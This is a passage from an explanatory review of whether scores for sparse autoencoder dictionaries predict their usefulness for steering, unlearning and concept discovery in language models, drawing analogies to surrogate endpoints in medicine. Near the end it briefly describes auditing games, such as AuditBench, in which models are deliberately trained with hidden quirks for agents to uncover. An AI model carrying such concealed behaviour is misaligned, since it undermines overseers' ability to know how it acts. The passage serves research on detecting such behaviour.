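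None of these studies reports such a correlation. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses probing only to check that its gains in reconstruction don't make probes worse. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) measures explained variance, loss recovered, an automated interpretability score and accuracy on both collections of probing tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues also ran their probes on dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues had already scored for SAEBench. Researchers could therefore calculate, without training new dictionaries, how well each proxy predicts probe accuracy at a given L0.

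## Do better-scoring dictionaries give better steering and unlearning?

A probe only reads a model's activations, while steering and unlearning change them. A probe uses the dictionary's encoder, which determines when each latent fires, but steering relies on the decoder, which holds the direction each latent adds to the activations.

The automated interpretability score depends only on when latents fire, so Chanin could shuffle a dictionary's directions without changing its score. A high score therefore can't guarantee good steering. It could still predict good steering among the dictionaries people train, if the same training methods improve both the score and steering.

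### How AxBench measures steering

The usual way to steer with a dictionary is to add a multiple of one latent's direction to the activation $x$ on each token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f$$

Here $v_f$ is the direction of latent $f$, with length 1, and $m_f$ is typically the latent's highest activation on a sample of text. The researcher chooses the steering factor $\alpha$. For example, if the direction is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the highest activation is 10 and the factor is 0.5, the researcher adds $(3, 4, 0)$.

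A small factor may have no visible effect, and a large one makes the model ramble or ignore the question. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark that penalises both problems. A language model acting as judge gives each answer a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($C$), how well it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

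$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. A model that answers a cooking question by repeating "bridge" might get 2 for the concept and 0 on the other two ratings. Its score is then 0, although the ordinary average of its ratings is 0.67.

For each concept, Wu and colleagues generated answers to ten everyday instructions at each of 14 steering factors. They used five of the instructions to pick the best factor and reported its score on the other five.

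Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from public descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, and the dictionary method steered with the latent each description belonged to. Most competing methods learned each concept from up to 144 synthetic examples. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for the Gemma model to include the concept. They also measured how well most methods detected the concepts in text.

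| Method | Steering score | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for detecting and steering | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Dictionary, latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Dictionary, latent chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
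| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that steers with the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It beat the dictionary on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. But several other simple methods, including steering with the direction of a linear probe, did worse than the dictionary.

Detection accuracy was a poor surrogate for steering performance here. Choosing latents by detection instead of by description raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than either dictionary method.

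The benchmark favours dictionaries because every concept comes from one of their own latents, but it also penalises them when those latents are badly described. If a latent's description is wrong, the judge looks for the wrong concept in the steered text. Wu and colleagues point out that the descriptions tend to be about particular words and miss more abstract concepts, so part of the low score reflects bad descriptions.

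### Choosing latents by what they do

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that the problem is mostly that people choose the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to patterns in the text, while others mainly affect what the model writes next. People choose latents by the text that activates them, so they often pick ones that have little effect on the output.

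To tell the two apart, Arad and colleagues first find the 20 tokens that a latent's direction would make most likely if the model read it out directly. The latent's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplify the latent while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience,". The score is roughly the probability the model then gives the top-ranked token on the list.

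One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Turning it up moderately has no effect, and turning it up a lot makes the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81. Its top tokens are forms of "hair", and at the right strength it makes the model write a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair.

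Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. In a sample of 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, high input scores were common in the first half of each model and high output scores in the last third. This suggests why the automated interpretability score might fail to predict steering. Latents that respond clearly to the text score well, but many of them have almost no effect on what the model writes.

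Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench on the larger model, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Dictionary, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Dictionary, repeated with selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, published | 0.602 | 0.580 |
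| Prompting, published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The selected latents score about three times as high on steering as the published figures for dictionaries, but selection accounts for only part of the gain. At layer 31, Arad and colleagues got 0.387 without selecting latents, compared with the published 0.140. They suggest that they may have sampled different instructions, or that the judge is unstable. If their setup tends to give higher scores, ReFT-r1 and LoRA might also have scored higher in it. Selection raised the score over their own unselected result by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

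The averages also cover different concepts, because the dictionary's average includes only those whose latents passed selection, while the published scores for the other methods include all 500. CAST also kept only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, but it selected its placebo group the same way. A fair comparison here would score ReFT-r1 and LoRA only on the concepts that passed selection. Someone who needs a particular concept may also find that its latent failed.

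In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the descriptions instead. They used posts that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each forum, they looked for latents that fire often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others, removed those with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent.

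On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's published LoRA score, but less well than prompting. Prompting improved too, which suggests that short tags are easier concepts than the original descriptions. But the gap between dictionaries and prompting on the concept rating nearly closed, so easier concepts can't be the whole explanation.

Dropping the output score from their procedure made only a modest difference. This is surprising if the latents that respond to the text are mostly different from those that affect the output. Matching latents with tags may already favour latents for broad topics, which could both respond to the text and affect the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores isn't the best strategy. Latents whose directions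 resemble that of a probe for the target behaviour tend to steer about equally well, even if some rank lower.

Dictionaries can therefore steer much better than AxBench first suggested, though still not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen see steering mainly as a research tool, because it damages the model's normal behaviour. They value it as a way to check a latent's description. If turning up a latent makes the model write about baseball, the description "baseball" is probably not an accident of the texts used to find it.

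### Ninety dictionaries

These studies compare ways of using a dictionary. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* tests most directly whether a proxy metric predicts steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 dictionaries and gave each an automated interpretability score and a steering score.

They used one middle layer in each of three models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba. For each model they trained dictionaries with five architectures (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) at six L0 values, from about 50 to 820. Every dictionary had about 16,000 latents. Both scores are averages over 100 randomly chosen latents per dictionary.

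A good proxy for steering would save many hours of computing time. Scoring one dictionary's interpretability took about 10 minutes, while scoring its steering took 15 to 23 hours on the same two graphics cards.

To compare the two rankings, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which counts pairs. Take any two dictionaries. If the one with the higher interpretability score also steers better, the pair agrees, and if it steers worse, the pair disagrees. Without ties, tau is

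$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four dictionaries make six pairs. If five agree and one disagrees, tau is $(5 - 1)/6 = 0.67$. Tau runs from −1 to 1, like Spearman's rank correlation, but its meaning is more direct because the share of pairs that agree is $(1 + \tau)/2$. A tau of 0 means that the dictionary with the higher interpretability score is the better one in half the pairs, as expected by chance. Wang and colleagues used a version that also adjusts for ties.

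Across all 90 dictionaries (4,005 pairs), Kendall's tau between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable dictionary in a pair steers better about 65% of the time (95% confidence interval 58% to 71%).

For a rough comparison with medicine, if the two scores followed a joint normal distribution, a tau of 0.298 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.45, or an $R^2$ of about 0.2. That is higher than the 0.03 for complete response in breast cancer and far below the 0.85 for disease-free survival.

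Tau was also positive within each of the three models (0.22 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.31 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.46 for Qwen), so pooling them doesn't seem to have created the association. However, the result for Gemma-2-2B is compatible with no association.

Tau also varied by architecture. It was between 0.32 and 0.42 for four architectures and −0.20 for Gated dictionaries, but the Gated result could be chance because there were only 18 dictionaries per architecture.

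### Does the link depend on sparsity?

The association was strongest for sparse dictionaries. The intervals below come from the version of the paper published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

| L0, approximately | Kendall's tau | 95% interval | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 | 59% |
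| 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 | 48% |

If these estimates are right, the interpretability score is a fairly useful guide to steering at an L0 of 50 and useless above 500, so it is most informative in the range that researchers normally use. But each row has only 15 dictionaries, and the intervals are wide. The negative values could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that more interpretable dictionaries steer worse at high L0.

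Each row also mixes dictionaries from three models, so 75 of its 105 pairs compare dictionaries trained on different models, and only 30 compare two architectures on the same model. The 0.54 could therefore partly reflect differences between Gemma and Qwen. The Qwen dictionaries had the highest average steering score, 0.171, compared with 0.133 and 0.142 for the two Gemma models.

A researcher choosing between architectures would want to compare dictionaries with the same model and L0, but none of the reported values holds both fixed. The 90 dictionaries contain 180 pairs that match on both, so Wang and colleagues' data could give at least a rough answer.

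Wang and colleagues found that the interpretability score is a better predictor of steering among sparse (low-L0) dictionaries. Jørgensen and Hansen present their results as conflicting with this, because low-L0 and high-L0 dictionaries steered about equally well in their experiments. But both findings can be true, since the score can be a better predictor among sparse dictionaries even if they don't steer better on average.

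### Is 0.3 too low or too high?

Noise has probably weakened the measured association. Wang and colleagues estimated each dictionary's steering score from 100 of its 16,000 latents, using five test instructions per latent and a judge that may be inconsistent. They didn't report how much the scores vary between repeated measurements. If the scores are as noisy as many of those in SAEBench, the true association could be considerably stronger.

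The steering measurement could also have inflated the association, because the same written description enters both scores. A poor description lowers the interpretability score because the judge can't use it to predict where the latent fires. It also lowers the steering score, because the judge who rates steering looks for a concept that the latent doesn't represent. One latent's description covered sports, programming and keywords from various contexts, and it's hard to see how a text could clearly include that.

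So a training method that made latents' triggers easier to describe might raise both scores without making the latents more useful to someone who already knows what they want to steer towards. Each dictionary was also tested on its own set of 100 concepts, and some sets were probably easier than others. Scoring all 90 dictionaries on one shared list of concepts, such as the Stack Exchange tags, would remove both problems.

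Wang and colleagues test only one proxy metric against steering. They also measured loss recovered and several other SAEBench scores for the same dictionaries, so they could calculate whether better reconstruction predicts better steering, but they don't report that result.

### Does the link vanish for the best latents?

Wang and colleagues suspected that the association was weak because many of the included latents can't steer at all, so they developed their own way to select latents. They amplified one latent while the model continued a neutral phrase, and measured the change in the negative logarithm of the probability of the most likely next token. If that probability goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the change is about −0.59. Latents that cause a large change in either direction are candidates for steering.

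Selection more than doubled the average steering score for every model:

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These gains are probably somewhat overestimated. For each dictionary, Wang and colleagues tried several selections of latents, some with only a few, and kept the one that steered best. The highest of several noisy averages tends to be high partly by chance.

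They then compared the dictionaries' interpretability scores with how much each had gained, and found a tau of −0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07). They conclude that for the latents that steer most effectively, interpretability is at best irrelevant and may be harmful.

The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. In the 2025 preprint, the gain is the percentage improvement over the dictionary's own starting score:

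$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score after selection} - \text{score before selection}}{\text{score before selection}}$$

A dictionary that starts low can gain more in percentage terms and still end up worse. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Interpretability score | Steering before | Steering after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 200% |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 140% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 110% |

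The interpretability score ranks these dictionaries in the same order as their steering scores, both before and after selection, but its tau with the gain is −1. Wang and colleagues had already found that more interpretable dictionaries tend to have higher steering scores before selection, so dividing by the starting score would lower the correlation even if interpretability still predicted the final score.

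Noise makes this worse, because a dictionary whose starting score is low by chance will appear to gain a lot from selection. The result therefore mainly shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much a dictionary benefits from selection, whereas someone choosing a dictionary for steering would care about its final score.

The published ICLR 2026 version may not have this problem, since a figure caption there describes a comparison between interpretability and the steering score after selection. Another problem is that the preprint's interpretability score is an average over 100 random latents, while the gain depends on the selected ones. A dictionary could therefore score well on interpretability even if the few latents that steer are obscure.

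To find out whether interpretability matters for effective latents, researchers would have to measure the individual-level association by comparing latents with each other. Wang and colleagues could do this because they gave about 9,000 latents both an interpretability score and a steering score, but they report only comparisons between dictionaries. Arad and colleagues cite earlier work by Paulo and colleagues, which found a weak negative correlation between how well a description predicts a latent's activations and the latent's causal role. That agrees with the finding that latents seldom have both high input and high output scores.

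As in medicine, a metric can predict outcomes at one level but not at the other. Within a dictionary, the clarity of a latent's description may be a poor predictor of how well that latent steers, even when a training method that makes latents clearer on average also makes them steer better.

### Unlearning by suppressing latents

Unlearning with a dictionary means steering a model away from an unwanted subject. Researchers pick latents that fire often on that subject and rarely on ordinary text, and set them to a negative value whenever they activate.

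Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested unlearning on two small Gemma chat models, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Because a model can get a quarter of such questions right by guessing, they used only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four answers. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for the older model.

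Setting latents to zero had almost no effect, so negative values were needed. In one case, changing a single latent for evolution and natural selection turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer choices. Changing randomly chosen latents either did nothing or harmed the model's other abilities.

With 10 to 20 latents, the newer model could no longer correctly answer a significant share of the biology questions. Farrell and colleagues compared this with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. At similar levels of unlearning, the dictionary method harmed answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, though it seemed to harm the prediction of ordinary text less. They concluded that either dictionaries or the way of using them would have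 to improve a lot.

They also tested whether the latents' directions mattered. When a biology latent fired, they suppressed a randomly chosen latent instead. This made unlearning much less effective in the newer model but worked just as well in the older one, which suggests that the older model's dictionary was only detecting biology questions and that almost any large push would then have spoiled the answers. A proxy metric might therefore have to measure how well latents detect a topic in one model and how good their directions are in another.

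Neither result shows that the knowledge is gone. The method changes activations while the model runs but leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who can switch off the intervention gets the knowledge back. Shone and Dunlap found that most unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge rather than remove it, which suggests that this problem isn't limited to dictionaries.

Researchers have continued to develop unlearning methods that use sparse autoencoders. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends suppressing latents only under certain conditions, and *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a dictionary to guide changes to the model's internal representations. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) proposes contrastive autoencoders, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026)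 proposes unlearning while the model is in use.

Finding out whether dictionaries with better scores work better requires using the same method with many dictionaries, because a good result with one dictionary doesn't show how others would perform. Farrell and colleagues left that test to future work.

### SAEBench's unlearning test

SAEBench does apply one method to many dictionaries. For each dictionary, Karvonen and colleagues try 16 settings, which vary how many latents they suppress, how strongly, and how often a latent may fire on ordinary text. They keep only the settings under which the model still correctly answers more than 99% of the questions on unrelated subjects that it originally got right. The dictionary's result is the lowest biology accuracy among these settings.

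The unlearning test is weak evidence about which dictionary is best, mainly because it covers a single subject. Unlearning can only be tested on material a model has learned, and Gemma-2-2B did well enough on just one of the existing question sets for unlearning. Sparse probing in SAEBench, by comparison, averages over 35 classification tasks. A dictionary that happens to have one good biology latent can score well on unlearning even if it would fail on chemistry or cybersecurity.

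The scoring rule probably adds noise. Farrell and colleagues had 300 usable questions on unrelated subjects for the chat version of this model. With that many questions, a setting passes if the model gets two fewer right and fails if it gets three fewer right, so one question can decide whether a setting with strong unlearning counts. Taking the best of 16 settings also favors those that scored well by chance. Chanin's audit didn't cover this test, so nobody has reported how much its scores vary between runs.

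Unlearning also depends on the layer. Karvonen and colleagues tested Gemma Scope dictionaries at three depths in each of two models. At the deepest layer tested, unlearning scores were near zero for every dictionary size, even though wider dictionaries had better loss recovered and interpretability scores. One possible reason is that the model has already computed its answer by then, so suppressing biology latents comes too late.

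### Does any proxy predict unlearning?

None of these studies reports a correlation between a proxy metric and success at unlearning, so the evidence is indirect. Basic ReLU dictionaries, which reconstruct worst in SAEBench, did about as well as the others at unlearning. This would be evidence against using reconstruction as a surrogate if the test were reliable, but the test is so limited that it could have missed real differences between architectures.

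A second hint comes from Ghosh and colleagues, whose dictionaries trained on different amounts of data differed little in reconstruction but widely in unlearning scores. Unlearning scores also depended more on the architecture, the L0 and the amount of data than scores on any other test did. Only some of the dictionaries trained on little data were effective at unlearning.

Two dictionaries can reconstruct activations about equally well and get very different unlearning scores. Either the reconstruction score doesn't measure something that matters for unlearning, or much of the variation in the unlearning scores is noise. Repeating the test on the same dictionaries would show how much is noise. Testing on a larger model that knows several hazardous subjects would show whether a dictionary that works well for unlearning one subject also works well for the others.

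## How far does the medical comparison hold, and how could a dictionary score be validated?

Researchers who rank dictionaries by reconstruction make the same kind of inference as the doctors who prescribed flecainide, from a marker to something they care about. This inference can fail for the same reasons in both fields.

One reason is that a score can improve in a way nobody anticipated when choosing the score. Flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats by slowing the heart's electrical signal, which probably also caused fatal rhythms. A dictionary can lower its L0 by leaving a general latent off whenever a more specific latent can also represent the general feature.

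Dictionary training is more likely than drug development to find ways of improving a measure without achieving the goal behind it. Chemists try a limited number of compounds, and a compound doesn't change in response to how many beats it suppresses. Training repeatedly adjusts millions of weights to reduce a loss that combines reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. If that loss can be lowered without finding the model's features, training may well lower it that way.

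Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why there is usually more than one way to get a good score. Suppose a model represents how much speech $s$ and how much music $m$ a sound clip contains, along directions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A dictionary with one latent for each reconstructs the activation perfectly. So does a dictionary whose latents measure the sum and the difference, if we ignore the rule that latents can't be negative:

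$$s f_1 + m f_2 = (s+m)\,\frac{f_1+f_2}{2} + (s-m)\,\frac{f_1-f_2}{2}$$

Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, even though neither latent in the second means "speech" or "music". Sparsity can distinguish them, because a clip with only speech needs one latent in the first dictionary and two in the second. But if speech and music always occurred together, both dictionaries would always use two latents, so their L0 would also be the same. Joshi and colleagues conclude that researchers need to check both that the loss is low and that the concepts vary separately in the data.

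The other reason is that a correlation across existing cases may not hold for the next one. Reconstruction looks informative among the older designs because basic ReLU dictionaries do worst both on it and on several other tests. But matching pursuit dictionaries reconstruct artificial activations best and recover the features poorly. Researchers who knew only the older designs would have expected them to recover the features well, just as doctors who knew only statins would have expected torcetrapib to save lives.

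### Where the comparison breaks down

The drugs tested in CAST killed people, while a researcher who picks a poor dictionary usually loses time. That lost time can add up. Chanin points out that designers make many small comparisons and build on whichever variant won, so an unreliable score leads them to pursue changes that only look like improvements and to miss real ones. Nanda and colleagues' team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they write that they think they would have progressed much faster if they had measured success on tasks instead of by reconstruction and sparsity. A bad dictionary could do more serious harm if someone relied on it to detect deception in a deployed model, but for most research a lower standard of proof than medicine's is reasonable.

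Checking the final outcome is also much quicker for dictionaries than for drugs. Scoring one dictionary on steering took Wang and colleagues less than a day, whereas a drug trial that counts deaths can take years. Doctors often use surrogates because they can't wait for the outcome, but that reason seldom applies to dictionary researchers. Researchers can also run two dictionaries on the same activations, while a patient can't take a drug and not take it at the same time.

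Dictionary researchers have no agreed outcome comparable to survival in CAST, which everyone accepts as important and which is easy to count. A dictionary that makes good probes may work badly for steering, and the best L0 differs between tests, so a score can be validated only for a particular use.

Medicine has a milder version of this problem. *From Survival to Significance*, a brief from a meeting the Duke Clinical Research Institute held in October 2025, criticises heart trials that count deaths, strokes and heart attacks together as if they were equally bad. One remedy is to have patients and others rank the outcomes by severity. Researchers could likewise agree on which uses of a dictionary matter most, but they would still be combining different things.

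The biggest difference is that the CAST drugs improved the marker and made the outcome worse, while for dictionaries most measured associations between proxies and usefulness are positive but weak, such as the Kendall's tau of about 0.3 between interpretability and steering. Complete response in breast cancer is a better comparison. Treatments that produced more complete responses didn't reliably delay relapse, but there was no sign that they made it happen sooner. Someone who trusts a proxy like this will often choose a dictionary that is no better, and less often one that is much worse.

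### Proxies as cheap screens

A weak proxy can still be useful for choosing what to test next, though not for declaring a winner. Suppose someone has 40 candidate designs but time to test only five of them on steering. If interpretability and steering scores have a correlation of 0.45, roughly what a tau of 0.3 implies, the five designs with the highest interpretability scores will steer about 0.7 standard deviations better, on average, than five picked at random. At the speeds Wang and colleagues report, scoring all 40 for interpretability takes less than seven hours, while testing them all on steering would take at least 600.

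Reconstruction error is also stable enough to give researchers quick feedback when they are fixing a bug or choosing a learning rate.

Imperfect measures can also lead to better ones. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, says that every current method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of, so the field has to start with weaker measures and gradually tighten them. The post compares this with AI capabilities research, which has progressed quickly with flawed benchmarks. One measure it favours is whether a model still works when its activations are replaced with ones simulated from the written descriptions. This resembles the test that Tigges and colleagues ran on neurons.

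To be useful, a dictionary seems to need only a rough minimum of reconstruction and sparsity. In SAEBench, keeping only the four architectures with the best trade-off between the two would have excluded Matryoshka dictionaries, which led on most of the scores. Defenders of proxies often argue that good scores are necessary even if they aren't sufficient. Joshi and colleagues say this about reconstruction and sparsity, but their claim is about whether a dictionary has found a unique set of concepts.

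Kantamneni and Engels suggest training dictionaries directly for usefulness or interpretability, even if reconstruction gets slightly worse. A screen based on reconstruction would penalize dictionaries that make this tradeoff. It makes more sense to use reconstruction to discard dictionaries that have plainly failed, and to decide between close candidates by their performance on the task.

### Do the tests measure the wrong outcome?

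Probing, steering and unlearning all start with a concept that the researcher has already chosen. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, argue that dictionaries are most useful for finding "unknown" concepts, meaning only that the researcher couldn't have named them in advance as the answer to a question. The question might be what makes people click on a headline, or which concepts a model uses to add two numbers. The answer can be a familiar concept, such as "surprise", if the researcher didn't know that it predicts clicks.

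If they are right, the poor results on probing and steering are weak evidence about how well dictionaries work for their main use. An ordinary probe can use information that a dictionary loses, and prompting steers language models well because they are trained extensively to follow instructions. But neither a probe nor a prompt gives researchers a list of candidate concepts to choose from.

Peng and colleagues rely mainly on two pieces of evidence. In one, Movva and co-workers looked for concepts that predict an outcome, such as how many people engage with a headline. They trained a dictionary on numerical representations of the texts, picked the latents that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests attract more readers. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant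 than prompting a language model, topic models or word counts did, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Using the original representations without the dictionary also worked less well. Movva is an author of both papers, so this isn't an outside assessment.

Lindsey and co-workers at Anthropic used a close relative of sparse autoencoders to study how a model writes rhymes. After the model finished a line of verse ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the second line, which ended with that word. The researchers changed the activations to confirm that the model was planning ahead. They also found that the model adds 36 and 59 by combining a latent for a final digit of 5 with one for sums of roughly 40 and 50.

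Nanda and colleagues agree that dictionaries are good for this kind of discovery, although they gave research on them a lower priority. Their examples include the discovery that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a person or thing.

Some faults in a dictionary also matter less when it is used for discovery. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can label every headline by whether it is about a protest and check directly, without using the latent again. The check will still give the right answer if the latent missed some protest headlines, whereas a detector built on that latent would keep missing them.

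But this check catches only false discoveries. If the dictionary has no latent for a concept, the researcher never gets a hypothesis about it to test. Korznikov and colleagues' tests with artificial features showed that a dictionary can reconstruct fairly well and still miss most features, especially rare ones. For someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour, missed features could matter more than false discoveries.

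Simpler methods may also catch up with dictionaries at discovery, as they did at probing. An ordinary probe could also find the full stops that distinguished ChatGPT's texts, but Kantamneni and Engels say that the dictionary made this much easier, partly because good tools for browsing latents already existed. They also doubt that the ordinary probe would have worked if the accidental cue had been only the second or third most important. They suggest a benchmark in which people have to do many such investigations in a short time.

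That comparison should also include plain neurons. Peng and colleagues justify dictionaries partly by saying that neurons mix many concepts, a claim several groups disputed in 2026. If neurons with written descriptions can supply the list of candidate concepts, a dictionary has to outperform them.

A suitable outcome for discovery is the number of true and useful findings an investigator makes with a dictionary in a fixed time, compared with the number the same investigator makes with other tools. Auditing games measure something close to this. Researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, then ask an investigator who doesn't know the quirk to identify it. In *AuditBench* (2026), the investigator is an AI agent that works until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the quirk. The researchers run the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, some of which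 include sparse autoencoders.

The main result is the uplift, the success rate with the dictionary minus the success rate without it. Suppose the agent finds the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with a dictionary and 5 of 16 without. The uplift is 19 percentage points, but its standard error is about 17, so one model isn't enough to show that the dictionary helped. A convincing test would need many models with different quirks.

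The quirks are also artificial, so it is unclear whether a tool that helps with them will help with behaviours that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison, but warns that results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the quirk into the model.

Neither of Peng and colleagues' two main pieces of evidence compares dictionaries with different scores, so they can't show whether a dictionary with better scores would lead to more discoveries. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent dictionaries with different scores and comparing how much each one helps it make discoveries. The interpretability score might predict usefulness better here than it does for steering, because the agent would choose which latents to examine by reading their descriptions.

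### How to validate a score

The evidence so far comes mostly from studies with other aims, and their dictionaries differ in several ways at once. A study designed to estimate the trial-level association, meaning how well a change in the score predicts a change in usefulness, could go as follows:

1. Choose one language model, one layer, one L0 and one use, such as detecting harmful requests. Write down the proxy and the task score before training anything.
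2. List training changes to test, such as new penalties, encoders and activation functions. For each, train a pair of dictionaries that differ only in that change, and retune the L0 if the change shifts it. Include changes that made the proxy worse. Published designs have mostly improved it, and a study limited to them would cover too narrow a range.
3. Train both dictionaries in each pair with several random seeds. Chanin regards three as the minimum for separating the effect of a design from luck. If a single run's score has a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two single runs has one of 0.014. With five seeds on each side, it falls to 0.006.
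4. Score some controls, such as dictionaries with frozen random parts. If they do as well on the task as trained dictionaries, the task can't measure what training adds, and the researchers need another one.
5. Use one set of tasks to tune settings such as the learning rate, and a different set to measure usefulness. Otherwise the score may reflect how well the settings fit those particular tasks.
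6. For each training change $i$, calculate the average change in the proxy, $\alpha_i$, and in the task score, $\beta_i$. Then fit the line

$$\beta_i = a + b\,\alpha_i + e_i$$

7. Use the line to predict the results of a few new training changes that played no part in fitting it, then measure them.

The slope $b$ is how much the task score tends to rise for each unit of improvement in the proxy. The intercept $a$ is the expected change in the task score when the proxy doesn't change. The scatter $e_i$ is the difference between the actual change in the task score and the change the line predicts.

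The regression should exclude the control dictionaries. Some kinds of control match trained dictionaries on certain tasks, but others, such as those with frozen decoders, explain much less variance and are much worse at causal editing. Including a few of these weaker controls could make the correlation look far stronger than it is among ordinary dictionaries, much as one extreme trial raised the correlation in the analysis of colorectal cancer.

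*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) trained dictionaries with 32 settings on each of two image models. The best dictionaries kept 90% and 93% of the original models' performance at recognising body parts, with AUCs of about 0.82 and 0.85. As a control, dictionaries for a model with random weights reached AUCs of only 0.61 to 0.65, but they explained 59% to 92% of the variance, which overlaps with the range for both trained models. Recognition performance therefore separated the trained models from the random control, but reconstruction did not.

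The study concludes that reconstruction is an inadequate proxy, and it certainly can't be used to tell whether a model has learned anything. But this doesn't settle whether better reconstruction means better recognition among dictionaries for the same real model. One of the real models had lower explained variance and higher recognition scores than the other, but that comparison is also inconclusive because the models themselves differ.

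Researchers can measure the proxy on some seeds and task performance on others, so that a lucky training run can't raise both scores and inflate the correlation.

The number of training changes matters more than the number of latents or texts. If 20 changes gave an $R^2$ of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.55, so the proxy might be useless or fairly good. With 80 changes, the interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.37. A study of this size is feasible for probing. For steering, even 20 changes with five seeds on each side would require 200 dictionaries, which would take 3,000 to 4,600 hours on one pair of graphics cards at the speed Wang and colleagues report. Twenty pairs could finish in six to ten days, or about a month for the 80-change study. The cost would be substantial for a university group but small compared with that of a clinical trial.

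### How large must a gain be?

An $R^2$ describes how well a proxy works on average, but someone with a new dictionary needs to know whether the gain they measured is large enough to expect a gain on the task. Medical statisticians address the equivalent question with the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the marker that predicts a benefit for patients with reasonable confidence.

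Suppose the regression gives a slope of 0.5 and no intercept, and its 95% prediction interval is 0.02 on either side of the line. The prediction interval is the range in which the next training change's effect on the task should fall 95% of the time. For a proxy gain of $\alpha$, the lower end is

$$0.5\,\alpha - 0.02$$

This is above zero only if $\alpha$ is greater than 0.04, so the surrogate threshold effect is 0.04.

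| Gain on the proxy | Predicted gain on the task | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 to 0.04 |
| 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |

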